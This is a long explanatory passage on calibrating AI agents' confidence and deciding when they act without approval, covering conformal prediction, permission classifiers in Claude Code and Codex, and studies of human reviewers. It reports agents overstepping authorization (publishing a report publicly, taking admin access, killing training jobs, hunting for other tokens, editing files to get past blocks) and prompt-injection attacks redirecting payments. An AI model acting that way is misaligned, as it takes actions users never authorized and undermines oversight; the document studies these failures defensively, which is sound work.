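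In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple classifier to estimate an agent's chance of success from 48 features of its run, such as how the token probabilities changed from one step to the next. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the classifier's calibration error was 0.102, compared with 0.454 for the agent's stated confidence. It also separated successes from failures better, with an AUROC of 0.706 compared with 0.593. On HLE, a harder set, the calibration error was 0.031 compared with 0.656, but the AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.644 compared with 0.614, so the classifier had mostly learned how rarely the agent succeeded. It also used features of the finished run, so any harmful action would already have happened by the time it produced an estimate.

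### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that limits the error rate even if the scores are badly calibrated. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a method for robots that take spoken or written instructions. Suppose somebody tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model suggests four possible next steps, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps the options with probabilities above the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks for help.

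To find the cut-off, people label the right option in a set of example situations, and the builder records the probability the model gave it. If there are 99 examples and the user accepts a failure rate of 15%, the cut-off is the 85th-highest of the 99 probabilities. When a new situation comes from the same source, the probability of its right option is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least an 85% chance of reaching the cut-off, in which case KnowNo keeps the right option. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a slightly stricter calculation.

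In a task with several steps, the robot's earlier actions affect the situations it faces later, so the steps can't count as separate examples. Ren and colleagues treated each whole task as one example and recorded the lowest probability the right option received at any step.

A robot arm sorting toy food with a target success rate of 75% completed 74% of the tasks, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help in 92% of the tasks. In a kitchen, with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, which the robot can still fail to carry out.

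Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen planning with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. The robot still reached 87%, but it asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%. A score with poor discrimination doesn't break the guarantee, but it makes the robot ask for help more often.

The guarantee includes successes that depend on human help, and it assumes that people always choose correctly when asked. It doesn't limit the error rate of the actions the robot takes alone. If a robot asks for help in 70 tasks out of 100 and acts alone in 30, a 15% failure rate allows 15 failures, all of which could be among the 30 it does alone.

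Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of harm. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, used it to protect people who let an agent operate their phones. A separate model estimates the risk of each proposed tap or piece of typing, and CORA carries out those below a threshold. The builder picks the loosest threshold for which

(harmful actions let through + 1) / (labelled actions + 1) ≤ the user's limit

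With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, the threshold can let through nine harmful ones. The formula divides by all proposed actions, so it doesn't ensure that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, as Feng and colleagues say it does. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and carries out 100 without approval, 10 of them harmful, it meets the 1% limit even though 10% of its autonomous actions were harmful.

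An average error rate can also hide a rare but serious kind of mistake. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which text on a web page or in an e-mail changes where an agent sends a payment or message. Only about 12% of the details in the agents' actions specified a destination, so a limit of 1% bad details overall could allow attackers to change about 8% of the destinations. In one test, a method with an overall limit of 10% let through bad details that made up only 2.9% of all details but included every destination the attackers had targeted.

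Rahman and colleagues propose a separate limit for each kind of detail, which requires enough examples of each. With n examples, the lowest limit the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. Each model had between 145 and 531 examples of destinations, but at most 22 of passwords and other credentials.

### When the cases change

These guarantees assume exchangeability, which means roughly that the new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones and that their order doesn't matter. Suppose 90% of the labelled invitations came from colleagues and 10% from strangers. The cut-off keeps the right reply in 99% of the invitations from colleagues and 60% of those from strangers, or about 95% overall. If the user then changes jobs and half of her invitations come from strangers, the overall figure falls to about 80%, even though the agent and the cut-off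 haven't changed.

If a builder knows what has changed, she may be able to correct for it. Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labelled actions from the apps that people now use more. In the calendar example, the builder would count invitations from strangers more heavily and choose a new cut-off. This works only if strangers still send the same sort of invitations as before, so it doesn't help when an app has a new layout or an attacker has found a new trick.

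*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends watching for such changes over a moving window of recent cases and choosing the threshold again when they become too large. This requires someone to label new cases, and the agent may make mistakes before anyone notices the change. Rahman and colleagues claim a guarantee only when the cases are exchangeable or just after recalibration. Otherwise, they report only how often the method stayed within its limit.

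Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 harmful phone tasks that people had written separately from the data used to set the threshold. CORA was much better than AutoGLM, an unprotected phone agent, at recognising when to intervene, but its reported harm rate was higher, at 4.37% compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM alone.

### What to measure before setting a threshold

Suppose a builder wants a calendar agent to send a reply without approval only when such replies are right at least 95% of the time. She first has to define "right", for instance as the reply the user would have chosen. Whether the user wants the agent to send it is a separate question. She should then collect invitations from the kind of people who will use the agent, along with the replies they chose before seeing its suggestions. Otherwise she may count a careless click on a suggestion as evidence that the agent was right.

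She can choose the threshold using some of the invitations, but she needs to test it on others. One of Alves and Vermeersch's text-only classifiers had a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy but reached only 94.2% on answers not used to choose the threshold. On the test invitations, she should measure the accuracy and coverage of the replies above the threshold. If 59 such replies in a row are right, she can be 95% confident that the agent meets her target on invitations like these. If some are wrong, she needs a larger sample.

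Anyone setting a confidence threshold should check whether the agent's confidence score predicts success better than a trivial baseline, such as a constant or the number of steps taken. For a task with many steps, they need to know how the whole task turned out and how well the score performed at the points where the agent would have to decide whether to act without approval. They should test rare and serious actions separately, and have the agent ask for approval before any kind of action for which they have too few examples.

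Once the agent starts sending replies without approval, its builder can no longer see what the user would have chosen. Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people keep reviewing a share of the high-confidence answers. The calendar agent could hold back one in twenty of the replies it would have sent and ask the user to answer those invitations herself, without showing her its prediction. The builder could then compare her answers with the agent's and choose a new threshold if the agent's accuracy had dropped.

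## Being confident and being permitted

Maes and Kozierok's calendar agent predicts what its user would do, so a high confidence score suggests both that a reply is right and that she would agree to the agent sending it. The evidence of consent is weaker, because she may want to write some replies herself, but for routine meetings the score can indicate both fairly well.

Agents in 2026 are usually given a goal. A programmer asks the agent to make a failing test pass or get a report to her colleagues, and the agent looks for actions that will achieve this. Its confidence is then mostly about whether an action will work, and it may be almost certain that an action will work even though nobody has authorized it.

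### Three actions that Claude attempted

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that Claude, the company's language model, attempted while working for Anthropic staff. Claude was running in Claude Code, a coding agent that edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. An automated permission check, a separate program that allows or blocks each action, stopped all three.

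In the first case, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Suppose Claude had a do-it threshold of 0.95 and scored each upload by its chance of succeeding. Public sites accept uploads from almost anyone with an account, so the score might have been 0.99, and Claude would have published the report. A threshold of 0.999 would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked most uploads to the internal drive, where an upload had just failed.

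In the second case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Raising the threshold could have made this worse, because taking more access than a task needs is often the surest way to complete it. An administrator can certainly read the bills, whereas a narrow role might lack some permission. Anthropic doesn't report any confidence scores, but if Claude had, for example, put the chances of success at 0.999 for the broad role and 0.9 for the narrow one, a threshold of 0.95 would have made it ask about the narrow role and grant the broad one without asking.

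In the third case, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods, which are groups of programs running on a computer cluster. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic doesn't explain why. If Claude wrongly believed that nobody was using the processors, a calibrated score for that belief might have led it to ask. If it knew the jobs belonged to other people and was clearing them out of the way, more certainty about the facts wouldn't have helped.

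Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes a similar distinction between honest mistakes and overeager behaviour. An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by assuming a shared resource is a test one. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. In one example, an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Greater confidence that a token would work would not give the agent permission to use it.

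Another example is closer to the calendar agent. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The user had authorized it to cancel one job, but it was guessing which one. A higher threshold might well have helped, provided the score reflected how uncertain the match was.

### Predicting that the user would agree

A builder could avoid some of these problems by having the agent estimate whether the user would approve of an action, not whether it would work. In the model used in *Act or Escalate?* (2026), the right answer is whatever the person prefers, and the agent asks her if its confidence that it has predicted her preference correctly is below a threshold. An agent that expected its user to object to publishing the report would then have a low score and ask.

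*Act or Escalate?* also points out that whenever an agent acts, it implicitly decides not to ask. An agent can therefore have a threshold even if nobody set one. The paper looks for this threshold by varying the accuracy of the agent's predictions and finding the level at which the agent asks half the time.

Predicted approval is a better basis for acting than predicted success, but it is hard to estimate for the actions that matter most. The calendar agent could learn from hundreds of replies by the same person. A coding agent probably has no record of its user deciding whether to grant someone full control of a cloud account, because she has never faced that decision.

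Permission that a person gives also differs from permission that an agent predicts she would give. If the agent is 99% sure she would agree and goes ahead, in one case out of a hundred it does something she would have refused, and she gets no chance to refuse. She may not mind this for lunch invitations, and she can allow it by setting a do-it threshold. But only she can allow it, and the agent can't obtain her permission by becoming more certain that she would grant it.

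Sometimes the user's approval isn't enough. An employee may be happy to put a report on a public site when her employer would object. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling agents in companies, separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organization's authority to let it proceed. It lists operations that might need a person's approval, such as permanently blocking a bank account or restarting a safety-critical industrial process. If nobody answers in time, the operation ends or stays on hold. The early Friday agents in Electric Elves, by contrast, acted on their own when nobody answered.

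### Rules that combine conditions

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a rule with three conditions:

ask if the chance of success is below the threshold, or the action is irreversible, or its cost exceeds the agent's budget

Any one of the conditions is enough to require approval, so under Roitman's rule an agent with a confidence of 0.9999 still has to ask before it does something irreversible. The cost rule, p > 1 − c/L, instead allows an agent to take even a very harmful action if it is sure enough of being right.

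*Think Before You Act* (2026) gives an example of such a rule. A procurement agent plans to order $45,000 worth of goods from a verified supplier. The order is irreversible and exceeds a $10,000 limit, so the agent suspends it and sends it to the supply chain manager, who approves it. The agent is right about the order, but it has to ask because the manager decides on orders of that size.

The agent doesn't always have to ask when a rule blocks its choice. In another of the paper's examples, a manipulated message leads an agent to choose a supplier that isn't on the company's verified list. The agent switches to a verified supplier and continues.

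A rule that an agent must ask before any irreversible action would, taken literally, make it ask before sending an e-mail that reads "Thanks, see you at three." *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) therefore sorts actions by how much damage they could do as well as by whether anyone can undo them. Categories that are too coarse block safe actions, but making them too fine creates ongoing maintenance. A budget also needs to cover total spending, or an agent with a $10,000 limit could place five orders of $9,000 without asking.

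Roitman's rule would probably have caught two of Claude's three actions, because other people can copy a report as soon as it is public, and stopping a training job may destroy unsaved work. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitive data among the conditions for asking, along with irreversibility and low confidence. The sensitive data is another reason to stop the upload.

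Granting the administrator role might have met all three of Roitman's conditions. It was almost certain to work, it cost nothing, and someone could withdraw the role in a few seconds. A cautious builder might still class the action as irreversible, since withdrawing the role doesn't undo whatever its holder did in the meantime. But a much simpler reason to stop it is that the user asked for read-only access to billing. The check can detect that mismatch only if it compares the action with the request.

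### Levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak agent can be designed to do a simple task largely on its own.

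They describe five levels, named after the user's role. Their example is an agent that someone has asked to help her understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps when she wants it to. It may suggest a search query or summarise a report, but it doesn't act on its suggestions until she approves them.
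- **Level 2, collaborator.** They divide the work. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data, and she can edit its plan or take over its part at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user which literature to explore and whether its sources are reliable. She directs it through comments and requests, without taking over the work herself.
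- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it can't continue without her, for example because it needs a password or her consent to a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent does everything, including finding ways around obstacles. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but she can't otherwise intervene.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and act on it. Agency depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. A developer can therefore limit what an agent might do by giving it fewer tools or by involving the user more often.

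The description of level 4 leaves open how an agent can reliably know when to seek approval. A developer can tell the agent to ask before consequential actions, but it may not recognise which actions are consequential. An agent that mistakes a shared cluster for its own test cluster will treat clearing it as harmless, so it won't ask.

In Feng, McDonald and Zhang's example, the user can say in advance which actions need her approval, such as logging in to a website. This works for actions she can foresee, but someone who asks an agent to put a report on an internal drive is unlikely to add that it mustn't publish the report instead if the drive is down.

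The levels also describe an agent as a whole, while permission can vary from one action to the next. A calendar agent that only suggests refusals but sends acceptances by itself is at level 1 for refusals and near level 5 for acceptances. An agent's level therefore doesn't determine whether it may take a particular action.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode in March as an alternative to approving every file change and command, or skipping the prompts altogether. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code decides about each action in this order:

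1. If the action matches a rule that the user has written, the rule usually settles it. The rule may allow the action, block it or require a prompt.
2. Claude Code allows actions that only read information, and edits to files in the folder where the user is working, with a few exceptions such as protected files.
3. A second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews almost everything else and allows or blocks it.

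Claude Code suspends very broad permissions while auto mode is on. A rule allowing any command that starts with "python", for instance, would let Claude run almost anything in a Python program without the classifier checking it.

The classifier judges whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with her goal. Anthropic instructs it to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. It also has to consider what an action would do, so if Claude writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the program and not just the command that starts it.

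The classifier has its own list of rules, and Anthropic sets out which take priority. A few prohibitions are absolute, including one on sending private data to outsiders. Others cover destructive actions that a user might legitimately want, such as a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. A listed exception or the user's explicit request can lift these. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

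A user can also give and withhold permission in conversation. Anthropic says that an approval must name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite, and that it normally covers one action. If the user says "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployment until she lifts the restriction in a later message. Claude's own conclusion that she has finished her review doesn't lift it. However, Claude Code sometimes shortens a long conversation, which can remove the message containing the restriction, so a user who wants a firm guarantee has to write a rule.

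The classifier receives the user's messages, the user's written project instructions and most of Claude's actions. Anthropic withholds Claude's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something similar. It also withholds the results of actions, such as the text of a web page, because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't identify where a detail came from. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's name or made it up.

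When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once she approves an action. For the failed upload, the check blocked the use of the public site and prompted her to decide what to do next. For the billing request, it detected the mismatch between the access she had asked for and the role Claude had chosen.

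### How Codex Auto-review decides

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. By default, it can change files only in certain folders and can't use the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox limits what Codex can technically do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. A third setting determines whether the user or Auto-review, a separate agent, answers these requests.

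OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes automatic review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as changing a file in another folder or connecting to a new website. Codex doesn't need a review for anything the sandbox already allows.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex ran 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Without Auto-review, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

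The reviewer considers what the user intended, the environment, the security policy and the action's likely effect. It is meant to block actions such as exposing passwords, weakening security settings and deleting data. Like Anthropic's classifier, it can approve an action that would normally count as risky if the user explicitly asked for it.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer also receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, though not its hidden reasoning. It could therefore see from an earlier result that a job belongs to somebody else. It can also look up missing information, although OpenAI says it rarely does. But it also reads the sort of explanations and outside text that Anthropic withholds from its classifier.

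If the reviewer refuses a request, Codex must not pursue the same result by a workaround. It has to find a substantially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex ends the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can overrule a refusal, but her approval covers only one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let her overrule the refusal.

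Neither company describes a do-it threshold that the user can adjust. She controls the agent by writing rules, naming places she trusts and saying what she wants. Both checks depend heavily on interpreting her words correctly. Anthropic found that when its classifier wrongly allowed a dangerous action, the classifier had usually detected the danger but treated something the user said as consent.

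### What confidence is still good for

Permission doesn't guarantee that an agent will do the right thing. Suppose a user tells it to delete the old backup, and two backups fit the description. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that she means the first. Deleting either would look like what she asked for, so a permission check may not notice a mistake, but the agent should ask her which one she means. It could use a rule that requires both permission and confidence:

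act if the user has authorized the action and p > 1 − c/L

The same applies to the edits that auto mode allows without review. The user has permitted Claude to change the files in her project, but Claude may still have misunderstood what she wants the program to do. Anthropic says auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions rely on them. This makes sense for someone who wants to leave a long task running. But an agent may need to ask because it lacks permission or because it doesn't understand the request, and automating permission decisions doesn't clear up a misunderstanding.

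A serious objection to relying on confidence is that the agent judges how much freedom it should have. With a do-it threshold, the most confident agent gets the most freedom, even if it is as overconfident as the frontier models Kaddour and colleagues tested. Maes and Kozierok's agent was less of a worry because it calculated its score by a fixed formula from cases the user could look at.

Trębacz and colleagues add that training the main agent to complete tasks pressures it to treat approval boundaries as obstacles. If the same agent decides whether it may use an administrator role, approving its own request also lets it finish the task. The procurement agent in *Think Before You Act* likewise reads the rules and decides for itself whether its plan complies. A separate reviewer doesn't have to complete the task, and its developers can test its decisions independently.

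The agent also shouldn't be able to change the rules. Auto mode blocks Claude from changing its own permissions, and Anthropic has the classifier ignore rules stored in a project's settings files, since a project from the internet could otherwise set its own permissions. Zhou and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as a setting of the software around the model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent new tools.

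A separate reviewer isn't fully independent if it runs on a similar model, because it may misunderstand the user in the same way. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review shouldn't count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless.

Still, the agent's own confidence can provide information that a reviewer lacks. In the "cancel my job" case, a reviewer that receives only the command may not be able to tell that the agent guessed the job's name, but the agent's score could reflect the guess. The agent can safely use its confidence to decide to ask about something the rules would have allowed, but it shouldn't be able to use its confidence to get around a block. A score of 0.6 for the job would be enough reason to ask the user, but a score of 0.999 for the administrator role would not let Claude grant it.

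## What human approval catches

People approve many of the mistakes that agents show them, especially when an agent asks often and its questions are hard to read. But the two-threshold rule treats a case as safe when the calendar agent's confidence is below the do-it threshold, because the agent will ask the user and she will look at it. The basic cost rule also assumes that she never approves a mistake.

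### What approval rates can show

According to Anthropic, in August 2026 users of Claude Code approved 97% of the prompts that asked about a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Anthropic cited these habits as a reason for making auto mode the default. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November interactive sessions started in auto mode on every subscription plan.

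Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users click reflexively, though it concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A careful user and a careless one can have the same approval rate. Suppose an agent asks for approval of 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A careful user who rejects those ten and another twenty that she would rather do differently approves 97%. A careless user who rejects thirty at random also approves 97%, but will usually let all ten harmful actions through.

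The rejected plans don't establish whether users spot dangers either. They show that users don't approve everything, but a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach.

Approving quickly can also be sensible. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 82% of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. If a mistake there takes a minute to undo, spending half a minute reading each prompt is mostly a waste.

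Many respondents admitted to inattention. Only 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. But 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so these answers can't replace a test of what they catch.

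### The planted command

Anthropic commissioned a research vendor to test whether people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. The vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands actually ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

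They blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only slightly more than auto mode alone. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. Perhaps the commands that auto mode allowed also looked less alarming to people.

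Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate didn't change. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

But a real decline would fit what researchers know about habituation, the tendency to stop noticing something that keeps appearing. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which repeated exposure to security warnings reduced people's attention to them. They also cite studies in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them.

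Automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking for signs that it is wrong, may also contribute. A permission prompt encourages this bias because the agent has already chosen the action and has usually been right so far. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* may have made the same kind of mistake when they didn't step in after the ship's navigation system failed.

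The 13.6% figure could be too low for ordinary users, because the testers had little reason to protect somebody else's code in a setting where nothing could go wrong. The figure could also be too high, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, while a real mistake may be harder to recognise.

The comparison also leaves out safe commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't say how often the testers or auto mode wrongly blocked a safe command in this study. In an Anthropic test from earlier in the year, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but that was an earlier version working on different actions.

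Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts on his weblog that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about attackers who hide instructions in material an agent reads. No such attack succeeded against auto mode in a test that Anthropic commissioned, but he wants more independent confirmation of that result.

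### When people catch more

People caught far more in an independent experiment. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond the tasks, such as reading the user's private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

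Of these participants, 34 approved or refused each action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the required actions, so they were clearly telling the two apart. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money, whereas a programmer often has to judge a raw command.

Yan's participants also had an easier job in other ways. They saw only 18 prompts in the whole day, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one planted command among many ordinary ones. The two studies also counted different things, since a participant in Yan's study who approved an unrequested action may have wanted it. For example, 88% agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% agreed to a public post saying that the user was travelling. The share of mistakes people catch therefore depends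 heavily on what they are asked and how often.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to let the company use their data. A language model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

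Anthropic compared how often flagged sessions with manual approval and in auto mode contained harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. At the level of damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, the rate was 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level tested.

These sessions involved real work, unlike the tester study. But Anthropic didn't assign users to a mode at random, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or habits. The model that rated the sessions could also have made mistakes.

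Comparing only flagged sessions can also mislead if the safety system flags one kind of session more often than the other. Suppose it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because it noticed attempts that auto mode had blocked. Then 6.3% of the first group and 2.4% of the second would both be 63 harmful sessions, and auto mode would have made no difference. Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged each kind of session.

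Anthropic says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Two outside firms, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, also tested auto mode with simulated attacks, but Anthropic gives no figures for people reviewing the same attacks. The comparison with manual review therefore rests on the tester study and the flagged sessions.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

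Auto mode did much worse in an independent test of requests whose limits were easy to misjudge. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling computing jobs, deleting old branches of a project, restarting services and deleting stored files. They varied how specific the wording was, how many items the request might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. A specific request might be "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", while a vague one might say only that the user's stale job "could use attention".

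For each request, the items the user had authorized Claude to change were fixed in advance. Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond this authorization. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorized actions.

Auto mode missed 115 unauthorized actions in the test, partly because it doesn't review edits to files in the user's project folder. That folder contained the lists of jobs and stored files, and when Claude couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it often edited the list instead. Unreviewed edits accounted for 51 of the misses. The classifier allowed the other 64, which were 70% of the 91 unauthorized actions it reviewed.

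Auto mode therefore gave little protection here. Claude completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with it and 29.7% with all permission checks switched off, a difference of about four tasks.

The main difference from the tester study is that its planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas cancelling a colleague's job can look exactly like cancelling one's own. The classifier doesn't receive the results of Claude's actions, so it may lack the information to identify the job's owner. Ji and colleagues suggest that it responds more to how much a command affects than to whether the user authorized that particular target. It caught more of the unauthorized actions when a request covered many items.

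The tests also used different versions of auto mode. Ji and colleagues tested it in April, and Anthropic had since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a project contains unsaved changes. When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, it warned that risky actions might get through if the user's intent was ambiguous.

Neither miss rate applies to ordinary use, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorized and unauthorized items side by side and used one model in an artificial environment. Another model judged whether each action was safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. Anthropic had earlier tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude overstepped, and auto mode missed 17% of them. Employees had refused some of these actions, so at least some people catch such mistakes.

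Ji and colleagues didn't test human reviewers. The user who asked for the cleanup might do better than auto mode, because she probably knows which jobs are hers. Anthropic's testers had no jobs of their own, so their 13.6% is weak evidence of how well people recognize an action they didn't authorize.

### The cost rule when reviewers miss mistakes

The basic cost rule can include the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches, h. If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is still (1 − p) × L, where p is its chance of being right and L is the cost of a mistake. If it asks, the user spends c on answering, and the mistakes she misses still cost (1 − p) × (1 − h) × L. Acting is cheaper when

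(1 − p) × L < c + (1 − p) × (1 − h) × L

Subtracting the missed mistakes from both sides leaves (1 − p) × h × L < c, so the agent should:

act if p > 1 − c/(hL)

If c is half a minute and L is ten minutes, a perfect reviewer gives a threshold of 0.95. With h at 0.136, c/(hL) is 0.5/1.36, or about 0.37, and the threshold falls to 0.63. These are the thresholds for the detection rates in the two studies:

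| Share of mistakes caught | Threshold for a 10-minute mistake | Threshold for a 1,000-minute mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.9995 |
| 59.6% (Yan's participants) | 0.92 | 0.9992 |
| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 0.63 | 0.996 |
| 5% (after fifty prompts) | 0 | 0.99 |

If the reviewer catches 5% of mistakes, asking about a ten-minute mistake is never worthwhile. Even if the action is certainly wrong, asking saves half a minute on average, and the question takes half a minute to answer. For the 1,000-minute mistake, the agent should still ask unless it is at least 99% likely to be right.

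The user may also refuse correct actions, as Yan's participants did with about 6% of the required ones. This makes asking for approval less useful and further lowers the confidence an agent needs to act without it.

### More autonomy, better questions or a different check

The threshold falls because asking has become less useful, not because acting has become safer, so a lower threshold isn't a reason to give agents more freedom. Suppose p, the probability that the agent is right, is 0.7 and a mistake wastes ten minutes. If the agent acts without asking, the user loses an average of 3 minutes. If it asks a perfect reviewer, she loses 0.5 minutes, but if the reviewer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, she loses about 3.1. With the weaker reviewer, the agent should act without asking, but the user still loses six times as much time as she would with a perfect reviewer.

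When a mistake would be serious, neither acting without approval nor asking the poor reviewer is a good option. Suppose the agent is 90% likely to have chosen the right contract, and sending the wrong one loses 1,000 minutes. Acting without approval then loses 100 minutes on average, while asking the poor reviewer loses about 87. Asking is better, but it leaves nearly all of the expected loss in place.

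Approval also gives an agent permission, which the formula leaves out. If a user wants to decide whether the agent may read her bank statements, her habit of approving requests too quickly doesn't authorize it to stop asking. She might reasonably give up questions about which folder to use, since she wanted those only to catch mistakes.

The formula treats h, the share of mistakes the user catches, as fixed, but it depends on how many questions the agent asks and how clear they are. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, and four are mistakes that would each waste 100 minutes of the user's time. If the agent asks about all 100 and she catches 5% of the mistakes, she spends 50 minutes answering and saves 20 on average. If it asks about only ten actions, including three of the mistakes, and she catches 17% of those, she spends five minutes answering and saves 51 on average. If clearer questions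 raise her detection rate to 60%, she saves 180.

Choosing those ten actions is difficult. The frontier coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were poor at predicting their own failures, so choosing by confidence score may miss the right ones. Asking for approval of actions that are hard to undo or affect other people is more promising, because a builder can identify many of these without relying on the agent's confidence.

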